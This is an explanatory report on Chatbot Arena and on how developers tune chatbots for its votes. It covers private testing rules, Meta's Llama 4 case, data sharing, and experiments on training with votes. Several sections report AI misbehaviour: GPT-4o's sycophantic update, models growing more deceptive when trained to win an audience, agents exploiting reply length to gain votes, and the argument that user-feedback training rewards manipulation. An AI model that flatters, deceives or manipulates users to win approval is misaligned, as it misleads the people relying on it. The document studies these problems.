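The operators first responded on social media that they had designed the policy to stop developers from just reporting their highest test score, because the site publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this response disappointing. A company can still enter dozens of models, release the top scorer and leave the other scores unpublished, and he thought this rewarded developers for gaming the ranking.

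The rule does stop a developer from advertising the score of a model nobody can use. Meta had come close to doing this that month, when the Llama 4 version that earned its high rank turned out to differ from the one it released. But the rule doesn't affect a developer who tests 27 versions and releases the one that scored highest.

Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model stating how many versions its developer had tested and what they scored. Readers could then correct for luck. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, readers could subtract about 13 points from the winner's launch score. When all of a developer's versions score well, the developer probably has a strong family of models, whereas one high score among mediocre ones suggests luck or a version that happened to suit the voters.

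Singh and colleagues propose stricter rules, under which the operators would permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, perhaps three at a time. The limit would have to apply to the whole company rather than to each model family, because outsiders can't check which family a privately hosted version belongs to.

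If Arena published every test, developers might run their tests elsewhere, because they may not want rivals to see the scores of failed experiments. Visitors would then lose the chance to try models early, which Willison says they enjoy. Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for private testing. Arena presents the practice as opening up something that AI companies otherwise do behind closed doors, although only the developer sees the scores of the models that visitors test.

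Without publishing anything more, the operators could also remove the luck that comes from testing many versions. They would use the private votes only to help the developer choose, and calculate the public score from votes cast after release. The developer would still gain from picking the version that best suits the arena's voters, and only Willison's footnote or a limit on versions would address that advantage.

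### What changed in the rules

In its April 2025 reply, Arena promised to state that all developers may test several versions privately. It also promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes after release, but only if more than 10 models had been in private testing in parallel. The table shows how the written rules developed.

| Rule | May 2024 | Mid-2025 | September 2025 | October 2026 |
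|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing several versions | Not mentioned | Open to all | Open to all | Open to all |
| Limit on versions per developer | None stated | System capacity | System capacity | System capacity |
| Votes needed | Until the rating settles | Until the rating settles | At least 1,000 | At least 1,000 |
| Warning label on scores from private votes | None | None | "Preliminary" | "Preliminary" |
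| Confirmation that the tested and released models match | None | None | None | For early releases |
| Scores of unreleased versions | Private | Private | Private | Private |

As promised, the operators stated the permission in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an interim text from mid-2025. The policy also committed them to sharing, from 1 July 2025, all the votes behind the public ranking. By September, LMArena was again promising only portions of its data. The full set of votes would have let outsiders recompute the public ranking, but wouldn't have shown how the unreleased versions had scored.

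Arena introduced the warning label in September 2025, calling it "preliminary". The rule is broader than Arena had promised, because it covers every privately tested model that the developer later releases, not only those tested in large groups. But it is weaker on when the label comes off. Arena originally proposed 2,000 fresh votes, while the policy requires only "enough fresh votes". The policy also doesn't specify whether the private votes still count after the label is removed. If they do, a score that was 11 points too high after 3,000 private votes would still be about 7 points too high after 2,000 fresh ones.

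By April 2026 Arena had added rules saying that it could not pause or stop a public model's test once it had begun, and that it would release the score at the end. This meets part of the critics' demand that no developer should be able to withdraw a score, but developers can still withdraw unreleased versions.

The other new rule covers scores that appear before a model's general release. A developer can get a preliminary score on the public list if it offers the model in the site's single-model chat, publicly commits to a full release within two weeks, and confirms in writing that the released version will be identical to the one people tried. Arena removes the model if the versions differ or the developer misses the deadline. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. In a statement about Llama 4 on 8 April 2025, which Willison reproduced, the operators had promised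 to update their policies. The written confirmation addresses the same problem of a released model differing from the one people tested.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still contained these rules in late October 2026. That version dropped a line letting developers choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, when submitting a public model. The closest thing to a cap on private testing is a rule that every battle must include at least one public model and that at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. This limits the total share of the site's traffic that private tests can use, but a single company can take as much of that share as the system has room for. The written confirmation applies only to the version the developer has already picked, so a company can test 30 versions, choose the highest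 scorer and truthfully confirm that it will release that one.

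## How developers have tuned models for arena votes

A developer who picks the best of several finished versions uses votes only at the end of development. Developers can also tune a model for the arena by training it further so that visitors will prefer its replies. They might train on arena votes directly, pay people to write prompts and judge replies like those on the arena, or reward traits that voters tend to like, such as length. Each of these methods can raise a model's score. Outsiders can't tell from the score which method a developer used, so most of the evidence comes from what companies and their staff have disclosed, and Meta has disclosed the most.

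### Llama 4 Maverick

In early April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. In a launch statement that Willison reproduced, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, wrote that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on the arena. That score put it second, slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The version with that score was not the one people could download. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers noticed Meta had described the tested model as optimised for "conversationality". The arena listed it accurately as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, but nothing told readers that the score didn't apply to the public model. Anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second would have got a different model from the one voters had liked.

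On 8 April the operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, including the prompts, replies and votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's replies were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emojis, which suggests that Meta had tuned it for the arena. Length probably helped more than the emojis, which had almost no effect on votes in the operators' wider data.

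The operators then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April. Style control had lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth. If length and layout had accounted for the whole advantage, the correction would probably have lowered it much further. The tuning may have changed other things that voters liked, such as tone or how directly the model dealt with a request. Style control may also correct too little for a model with unusually long replies, because it applies one length coefficient to every model.

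Two facts suggest not reading too much into 32nd place. The Decoder points out that many models had nearly the same score, and that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Al-Dahle, responding to complaints about uneven quality, also said that companies hosting Llama 4 would need several days to get it working properly. If he was right, the released version's first ranking may have been a little low.

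### What Meta admitted

Meta's first answers were vague. It told the news site The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. Al-Dahle denied a different accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in benchmark tests. His denial does not rule out tuning for the arena, which has no answer key to memorise.

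A few weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was much clearer in a podcast interview quoted by Willison (2025). He said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could be "way at the top", and that the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. He was arguing that benchmarks are easy to game, and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of a great model that was not near the top of the arena.

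This is the strongest evidence that a developer tuned a model for arena votes, because the head of the company described the tuning himself. His explanation suited him, since it made the public model's low rank look like a choice. But he had little reason to invent the tuning, and the operators had described the model in much the same way.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own company, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. His departure and his criticism of Meta's AI work in the same interview are reasons for some caution. His account matches what Meta had already conceded about the arena, but he adds that the practice extended to other tests.

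None of these statements explains how Meta tuned a version to appeal to voters, or whether it trained that version on their votes. Meta had tested 27 private versions in March, and developers could receive samples of the votes from such tests, so it probably had arena votes to train on. It could equally have used its own paid raters and entered the resulting versions in the arena to see which did best.

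### What the operators objected to

In a statement quoted by Willison, the operators complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised to optimise for human preference. They said Meta's interpretation of their policy didn't match what they expected from developers. The rules didn't specifically forbid testing customised versions, according to heise online.

The operators were also partly responsible, because they had put the experimental version on the public list. Their policy limited that list to models the public could use, so the version didn't belong there unless Meta was offering it through one of its own services.

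The operators' complaint was about disclosure. A company that tuned a model for the arena's voters and then released that same model would not have broken any rule, and it still wouldn't under the 2026 requirement that the tested and released models match. In a statement to TechCrunch after the publication of "The Leaderboard Illusion", the operators even invited all developers to submit more models and "to improve their performance on human preference".

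This kind of tuning doesn't mislead anyone who only wants to know which chatbot people prefer. But the charity choosing a model to write letters to landlords would take a second-place ranking to mean that the model writes good letters. The tuning is harmless to the charity only if the changes that win more votes also improve the letters.

### Who receives the prompts and votes

One of the two ways developers get arena data is by running their own models. A company that does so receives every prompt the arena sends to its model, but not the visitor's vote or the other model's answer. If a developer publishes its model's weights and someone else runs the model for the arena, the developer doesn't see the prompts either.

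The operators also share votes with developers, on terms that have changed over time. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024) offered developers who wanted to improve their models early access to data. They would get battles involving their own models, possibly with the opponent's name hidden, from the 20% of votes that LMSYS periodically published. The interim policy of mid-2025 allowed developers a sample of up to 20% of the votes from a private test.

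Arena dropped the percentage in its April 2026 policy. It removes personal details from conversation data collected in tests of unreleased models, then shares the data with the models' developers "to help them improve their models". It no longer promises to release the same data to the public later. A developer could therefore train a model on the tenant's request about her boiler. Arena tells visitors in its FAQ that it may share their conversations with developers.

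Singh and colleagues estimated how much of the data each developer received between January 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while the 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Even with 41 fully open-source models added, the open models' share was slightly smaller than that of OpenAI and Google combined. Across the period, proprietary models, whose developers don't publish the weights, received between 54.3% and 70.1% of the data.

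These figures are shares of battles, and Singh and colleagues didn't have records of what the operators sent to each company. The three categories add up to 100%, so each battle seems to count once for each of its two models. If so, OpenAI's models received many more than a fifth of visitors' prompts. If opponents were drawn at random, about 37% of battles would have included at least one OpenAI model, and about 35% at least one from Google. But OpenAI would have received votes from far fewer battles, because the operators shared only a sample.

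Shares of the data differ less between individual models than between companies. An average open-weight model received about 0.36% of the data. If the remaining 119 of the 243 models in the study were proprietary, they averaged about 0.52% each, or 1.4 times as much. Part of the large companies' advantage therefore comes from entering many models. Shares also varied within each group. For example, Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, but at their peak they appeared in battles far more often than Reka's models.

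Arena objected to how the critics counted open models, but that dispute is mostly about what counts as "open" and doesn't affect the figures for OpenAI and Google. It defended the unequal display rates by saying that it favours the best models, whoever makes them, and that the largest companies often have several.

That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the advantage. Highly ranked models appear in more battles, so the companies that make them collect more prompts and votes. If that data helps a company make models that voters prefer, its next model will also rank highly and collect more. The size of this effect depends on how much training on arena data raises a model's score.

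Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, argued that releasing all the arena data, so that everyone has the same data, would make the ranking fairer and force people to consider whether they care who is at the top. According to him, the operators think access to the data is good because it helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people.

His proposal would help small developers catch up but make tuning easier for every developer. A high rank would then depend even more on how hard a developer had worked to please the arena's voters. The proposal would also expose far more of what visitors had typed, so the operators would have to remove personal details from millions of conversations.

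### Evidence about other developers

Evidence that other companies use the arena to improve their models comes mainly from the platform itself. In its January 2026 funding announcement, LMArena (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models for "production use cases and user preferences". In May 2025 the company had claimed that its evaluations had influenced models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, as reported in Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform*.

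These statements come from a company that was raising money and had reason to emphasise its influence. But the named customers could easily contradict a false claim, so these developers probably do use the results in some way. They may train on the votes, look for subjects where their models do badly, or only compare scores before choosing a version to release. Arena openly encourages the last of these, telling visitors who come across a model with a code name that their feedback can "directly influence which models move forward".

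Google and OpenAI receive a lot of data, so they could train on it, and their private tests suggest that they pay attention to the scores. Neither fact proves that they tuned a model for the arena in the way Zuckerberg described. Companies might also want this data for ordinary reasons, such as finding out what people ask chatbots to do.

The allegation against xAI is more specific but less well supported. In July 2025 *Business Insider* reported on contractor projects meant to improve the coding rank of xAI's Grok 3. In a secondhand account, AI CERTs, which sells AI certifications, writes that Scale AI's contractor platform, Outlier, allegedly supplied prompts that resembled the tasks on WebDev Arena. WebDev Arena is Arena's separate ranking for building websites and apps. Critics called this "hillclimbing", meaning repeated small changes to improve a score on one test. Arena's chief executive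 replied that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model.

If the report is accurate, xAI was paying for help with an arena ranking without needing any of the arena's own votes. Limits on sharing votes wouldn't stop this, since anyone can visit the site, see what kinds of task people set and pay contractors to produce similar ones. Training on such tasks can also help users, since someone who wants a website benefits if a model has been trained to build them. It does harm when it teaches a model what wins arena votes but little that is useful elsewhere.

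### The paid evaluation service

The platform now earns its money from the companies it ranks. In April 2025, when it was becoming a company, LMArena said it hadn't fully worked out a business model but knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations to speed up development. That September it launched a paid service for AI developers and other businesses, described in its announcement *AI Evaluations*. Customers get detailed evaluations based on visitors' feedback, representative samples of that feedback so they can check the results, and guaranteed delivery times. The announcement places no restriction on using the samples for training.

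The business has grown quickly. Annualised revenue in the table is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Date | New funding | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | – |
| December 2025 | – | – | $30 million |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | – |

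According to Sacra, AI labs pay Arena by the volume of battles, votes and prompts when they test versions before release. This revenue doesn't recur like a subscription, so Arena's growth depends on how much testing the labs do. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Angelopoulos has said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. These firms sell human judgements that developers use in the later stages of training, including preference training, so Arena is competing for money that developers spend on improving their models.

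This creates a conflict of interest, because OpenAI and Google advertise their arena ranks when they release models and also buy evaluations from the company that produces the ranks. The platform promised at the launch to evaluate every model by the same method, without preferential treatment, and to rank all publicly released models "regardless of any commercial interest". It also promised to keep the leaderboard free, keep publishing important datasets, reserve a large part of the sampling for public and open-source models, and offer flexible pricing to non-profits and developers of open-weight models.

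Outsiders can check some of this, because the ranking code is public and anyone can test the method on the votes that Arena releases. But Arena releases only a fraction of its votes, and outsiders can't see how often each customer's unreleased models appeared. Arena's published policy on unreleased models doesn't mention payment, so readers can't tell from it how the tests it describes relate to the ones Arena sells.

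Arena has a strong commercial reason not to alter anyone's score. Customers pay for its evaluations because people trust the ranking, and a company that learned a rival had bought a better place would have good reason to complain. The best-documented complaints, by Singh and colleagues, predate the paid service and concern private tests and how often models were shown, rather than payments.

The conflict is more likely to affect the rules than the scores. For example, Singh and colleagues proposed limiting developers to three private versions at a time. If each version collects 3,000 votes, a developer that tests 27 of them uses 81,000 votes, while one that tests three uses 9,000. Such a limit could cost a company paid by volume most of the revenue from its busiest customers. Competition between customers doesn't prevent this problem, because all the large developers benefit from testing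 many versions, and the small developers that would gain from a limit buy the least.

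## What training on votes changes in a model

A company's share of the arena's data matters only if training on that data makes voters like the resulting model more. Singh and colleagues tested this with a small base model from Cohere. A base model has learned to continue text but not yet to answer requests. Fine-tuning turns it into a chatbot by training it further on example conversations. They fine-tuned three copies for 1,300 steps of 128 examples each, varying only the data. The share of examples that came from arena battles was 0% for the first copy, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers following instructions, mathematics, code and several languages.

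Each copy then answered the 500 English prompts of Arena-Hard, a fixed test that the arena's operators had built from visitors' difficult requests. GPT-4o judged the replies against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. The third column of the table converts the win rates into points with the formula behind the Arena score. The copies also took MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

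| Arena data in training | Wins against Llama on Arena-Hard | Gap to Llama in points | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues call this a conservative estimate because they didn't try to find the best mix or settings. But the copy without arena data started far behind, and most of the gain came from the first 30%. A leading company's chatbot has already learned from many conversations, so the same data would probably do less for it.

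Arena objected to the paper's claim of a 112% relative gain, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It pointed out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a model as judge and no human votes, and so isn't representative of Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues had anticipated this, noting that Arena-Hard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with the arena's own. The objection to the number is still fair, because a test can rank ordinary models well and overrate one that has trained on the same kind of prompt.

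The experiment also can't separate the effect of the votes from that of the conversations. This kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the replies in its data, and the experiment didn't include a copy trained on ordinary chats from another source, which might have helped just as much.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains don't carry over to other tasks, but the MMLU results support a narrower conclusion. With 14,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the third copy's drop of 0.6 could be chance. The second copy's drop of 2.1 is too large for that, but the third copy did better with more arena data, and repeating the training with different random settings can also change a score. It's safer to conclude that arena data taught the model no extra academic knowledge and did little damage to what it had. MMLU doesn't test whether the third copy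 would write the tenant a better letter.

### Prompts that come back

A model overfits when it improves on one test's particular prompts and judges without improving elsewhere. Visitors to an arena can ask anything, but they often ask the same things, which makes overfitting easier. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-prompt conversations that the arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing repeats within each month shrank the collection by 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-identical wordings.

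If 9% of next month's prompts are repeats, and a developer trains on them until its model wins 70% of those battles instead of 50%, the model's overall win rate would rise by 1.8 percentage points. That is about 12 points of score, almost half the gap between the first and tenth models in November 2026. The real gain is probably smaller, because many repeats are likely to be greetings and well-known puzzles that leave little room for improvement.

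Recent data also shows a developer what visitors ask about. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and Russian alone went from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The mix of topics is unusual too. In one public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of people asked about *Star Trek* and nobody mentioned Chaucer. A developer who knows the mix can choose training data to match it without copying any prompts.

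### Ten models and their own battles

The closest thing to an experiment with real votes is *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which tested whether AI agents can train a chatbot and then improve it using its users' feedback. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea of AI systems building better successors.) Ten agents, each running on a different leading model, had six days to make a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model. People at a conference on language models, and others online, then compared the chatbots in blind battles like those on Chatbot Arena.

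In the second round, each agent received the prompts, both replies and the votes from its chatbot's 213 to 276 battles, but not the opponents' names. It had three more days to improve its chatbot, which voters then judged in a new arena. NVIDIA's finished chatbot, made from the same base model, took part in both arenas unchanged. Huang and colleagues measured progress as the change in each chatbot's gap to NVIDIA's, with style control on.

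The agents could use the battles as they liked. By their own accounts, which the researchers did not fully check, four agents trained their chatbots to imitate the replies that voters had preferred. Four others used the battles as preference pairs, training the chatbot to favour the winning reply over the losing one. GPT-6 Astra picked out weak replies and wrote 76 corrected ones to train on, so its chatbot learned from the battles but not from the votes. MiniMax M3.1 Flash didn't train on its battles at all.

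The gap in the table is in points. The last column is a score from 0 to 100 on StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a chatbot gives with harmful requests.

| Agent | Use of its battles | Median reply in tokens | Gap to NVIDIA's chatbot | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Imitated winners | 61 → 508 | −207 → −35 | 12.2 → 1.2 |
| Step 5 Preview | Imitated winners | 326 → 322 | −160 → −62 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
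| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | None | 342 → 460 | −92 → −24 | 2.6 → 24.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Imitated winners | 269 → 375 | −156 → −96 | 31.4 → 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Preference pairs | 358 → 382 | −113 → −68 | 43.6 → 36.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | Preference pairs | 454 → 401 | −56 → −46 | 34.4 → 32.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | Imitated winners | 523 → 414 | −70 → −61 | 1.2 → 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Rewrote replies | 519 → 305 | +1 → +7 | 1.2 → 0.6 |
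| Kimi K3 | Preference pairs | 394 → 468 | −112 → −125 | 1.0 → 1.2 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Preference pairs | 335 → 322 | −69 → −83 | 1.2 → 0.3 |

Eight of the ten chatbots narrowed the gap, and the median gain was 28 points. Huang and colleagues report that feedback from people helped most agents, but they say their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The agents also had extra time, more computing power and unlimited access to public data. The chatbot that trained on no battles made the third-largest gain.

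Another weakness is that every chatbot was measured against NVIDIA's, whose own score was uncertain by about 105 points either way in the first arena and 49 in the second. If the first arena's voters happened to overrate it, all ten chatbots would seem to have improved, so the eight improvements aren't independent of one another. The largest gains also went mostly to chatbots that had done badly in the first round. These had the most to fix, but a very low first score is also more likely than others to be partly due to bad luck.

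The DeepSeek agent's gain of 172 points is too large to dismiss in this way, but the votes may have contributed less to it than the replies attached to them. The agent had ranked last, so opponents wrote the winning reply in most of its battles, and imitating those replies meant copying stronger models.

### Longer replies and better ones

Voters in these arenas preferred longer replies, as they do on Chatbot Arena. In the first round the longer reply won 72% of decisive votes, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. The table shows how many leaderboard points a typical difference in each feature was worth, with 95% intervals, beside the same conversion of the coefficients that LMSYS published in 2024.

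| Feature | First round, points | Second round, points | Chatbot Arena 2024, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 29 (−6 to 64) | 68 (42 to 97) | 43 |
| Lists | 51 (20 to 84) | 39 (11 to 64) | 5 |
| Headers | −1 (−33 to 30) | 20 (−3 to 44) | 4 |
| Bold | 39 (5 to 77) | −1 (−28 to 28) | 3 |

The intervals are wide because there were only 795 and 1,096 votes, so it isn't clear that tastes changed between the rounds. Lists seem to have counted for much more than on Chatbot Arena, perhaps because the audience was different or because it is hard to separate the effect of lists from that of length with so few votes.

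At least one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, then changed its chatbot's system prompt and training replies to produce longer answers. Another picked its prompts and versions with a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as length alone. Huang and colleagues found no record of any agent trying to persuade voters or tamper with the arena.

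Longer replies were also partly better replies. In the first round, a fifth of the DeepSeek agent's replies were shorter than 150 characters, which is too short for most people who asked for an analysis or an explanation. Its chatbot gained 305 points on the reference without style control and 172 with it, a difference of 133 points for length and formatting. The 172 points may still include some effect of length that the correction missed. But the chatbot's score on a set of programming problems also rose from 14.9 to 26.9, which voters' preference for long replies cannot explain.

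The GPT-6 Astra agent, which had described its first chatbot as often verbose, instead made its second write much shorter replies. With style control, the second chatbot stayed level with NVIDIA's, but in the raw ranking its deficit grew from 21 points to 93. It still made the largest benchmark gain of the ten.

Benchmark scores hardly changed across the ten chatbots. Huang and colleagues measure each score as a percentage of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's chatbot, and the median change was 2 points. Scores rose slightly on following instructions and multi-turn chat, and fell slightly on knowledge and scientific code. Changes in benchmark scores were unrelated to changes in human ratings (correlation −0.19). This resembles the Cohere result, in which replies became more popular and knowledge stayed about the same. The first round also gives some support to Cohere's use of Arena-Hard,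 which ranked the ten chatbots much as people did (correlation 0.85).

### Safety in the second round

The paper's most alarming result is a rise in harmful help from 2.6 to 24.5. This happened in the chatbot that didn't train on its battles, so imitating what voters chose can't have caused it. That agent had trained its chatbot on its own answers to public prompts and mathematics problems. None of the agents' instructions mentioned safety, and further training of any kind can weaken a chatbot's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

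None of the eight chatbots that did learn from votes became noticeably more willing to help with harmful requests, and the DeepSeek, Gemini and Muse agents' chatbots became less willing. On a test of honesty under pressure to lie, four of the eight improved and four got slightly worse. The MiMo agent's chatbot deteriorated most clearly. Its accuracy on questions designed to invite social stereotypes fell from 84.7% to 56.5%, because it more often named a person when the question gave no basis for choosing one. It had trained on pairs it had made itself as well as on vote pairs.

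The study ran each agent once, with a few hundred battles and a fairly small model. Within those limits, it found no sign that a modest amount of training on votes makes a chatbot dangerous. It provides little evidence about what happens when a company trains on hundreds of thousands of votes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that gave users' reactions more weight. GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and had begun to withdraw it by 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic, which means it agreed with or flattered people at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI.

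OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

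OpenAI released the update after it did well on the company's standard tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

These posts are OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and they don't report a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which doesn't show that the thumbs signal caused the problem.

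Like a thumbs-up, an arena vote comes from the person the reply addresses. But ChatGPT can remember a user, and people return to it for personal advice, while an arena visitor usually sends one prompt to two unnamed models. Seeing both replies may also make flattery easier to spot, at least when only one of them flatters. That protection is uncertain, because OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences among the measures it uses when it tries a model on a small group of users, and the measures for this update, taken together, favoured it.

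### Training to win an audience

El and Zou (2025) studied the same worry in a controlled experiment, reported in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title refers to competitors who each gain by doing something that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each text drew on a real source, such as a product description or a news article, and El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

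For each source, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different biographies, who chose between them. The model then trained on the version most of them preferred. In a second variant, it also learned to predict what they thought of both versions. The table gives that variant's results on sources the models had not trained on. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model. GPT-4o judged which texts were deceptive.

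| Task and model | Win rate after training | Deceptive texts before | Deceptive texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. In one post about a bombing, it changed the reported death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

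The paper's summary reports relative changes, which make the effect sound larger. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, and the 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing is about three more pitches in a thousand. The summary also pairs that 14.0% with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the gain came from the other training variant, in which deception rose by only 5.7%. Training reduced the Llama model's false claims on social media, so the harm isn't inevitable.

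Real people's preferences were close to the simulated ones in the case El and Zou checked. Participants who compared the Llama model's pitches from before and after training preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation. Nobody checked whether the participants had noticed the false claims.

The mechanism applies to arenas better than the numbers do. In both settings, training rewards whichever of two texts the audience picks, and the audience usually can't check the facts. But a sales pitch is meant to persuade, while most arena visitors want an answer to a question, and a false claim can lose the vote if the visitor knows the subject. Arena has found that several developers' newer models win more votes without becoming more accurate, which fits El and Zou's result but has other possible explanations.

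### Useful corrections and bad ones

Developers can also use votes to find real faults. In the second round of "RSI Arena", agents used the battles to find incomplete answers, needless refusals, repeated text and replies that stopped too early. Fixing these helps anyone who uses the chatbot. The Step agent's chatbot gained 98 points while its replies stayed the same length, which suggests that it didn't improve just by writing more. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

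A vote against a reply can penalise a fault or something the chatbot did well. Refusals are the clearest case. Users dislike them, with good reason when a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a computer process. But Movva and colleagues (2025) found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* that arena users also tend to vote against refusals in favour of toxic replies. They used a program to find consistent differences between the two replies in each pair, such as emojis or a refusal, and then measured which of these predicted the vote.

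A developer who trains on such votes without sorting them teaches the chatbot to comply with harmful requests as well as harmless ones. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the harmful examples in the arena data, and the resulting model did 37% better on safety with no loss of general performance. This is the most directly relevant evidence that developers can keep the benefit of votes without the harm, because it uses arena votes and changes only the ones that reward bad behaviour. The method depends on someone identifying those votes, which is fairly easy for toxic replies and much harder for a confident answer that includes an invented regulation.

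*WildReward* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary conversations, where there are no votes. It treats a user's next message as a judgement of the reply, so "Perfect answer" counts as satisfaction. A language model separately checks each refusal and labels it justified if the request was dangerous, so developers can avoid treating annoyance at a justified refusal as a sign that the chatbot should have complied.

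Clear instructions can also help a chatbot separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The DeepSeek agent told its chatbot never to refuse a harmless request, and the chatbot's score for harmful help still fell from 12.2 to 1.2.

Another approach is to use votes to find mistakes and then write better replies, as the GPT-6 Astra agent did. The agent also added a penalty for drifting from its first chatbot. The resulting chatbot was more honest and less risky on the safety tests, and its benchmark scores rose, though a single run can't show that the method was responsible. Its raw rating was lower, so the method is hard to recommend to a company that advertises its rank.

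Some developers may decide that training on votes isn't worth the trouble. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI did not go that far. It said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users' reactions look good. An arena can't easily measure long-term satisfaction, because people usually vote before they have used the answer.

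## Whether a voting user gives a model a reason to manipulate

On an arena, the person who receives a reply also judges it. Suppose a man writes that he is going to resign tomorrow and wants to hear that he's doing the right thing, and the reply makes him feel brave. If a paid stranger scores the conversation a week later, the score depends on what the stranger thinks of the reply. If the man votes, his feelings at that moment can decide the score. Training on his votes can then reward a model for changing his mind or mood instead of serving him well, which gives it an incentive to manipulate him.

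Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training a system to maximise a score gives it an incentive to influence the source of that score, and that this is a bigger problem with users than with outside raters. A model needn't want anything for this to happen, because training makes it more likely to write the kinds of reply that scored well, whether they were useful or only pleasing.

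The argument depends on four claims:

- A reply can win votes by some means other than being good.
- Developers use votes to train models or to choose between them.
- Training or choosing is effective enough to find those means.
- An outside rater would be harder to win over in this way.

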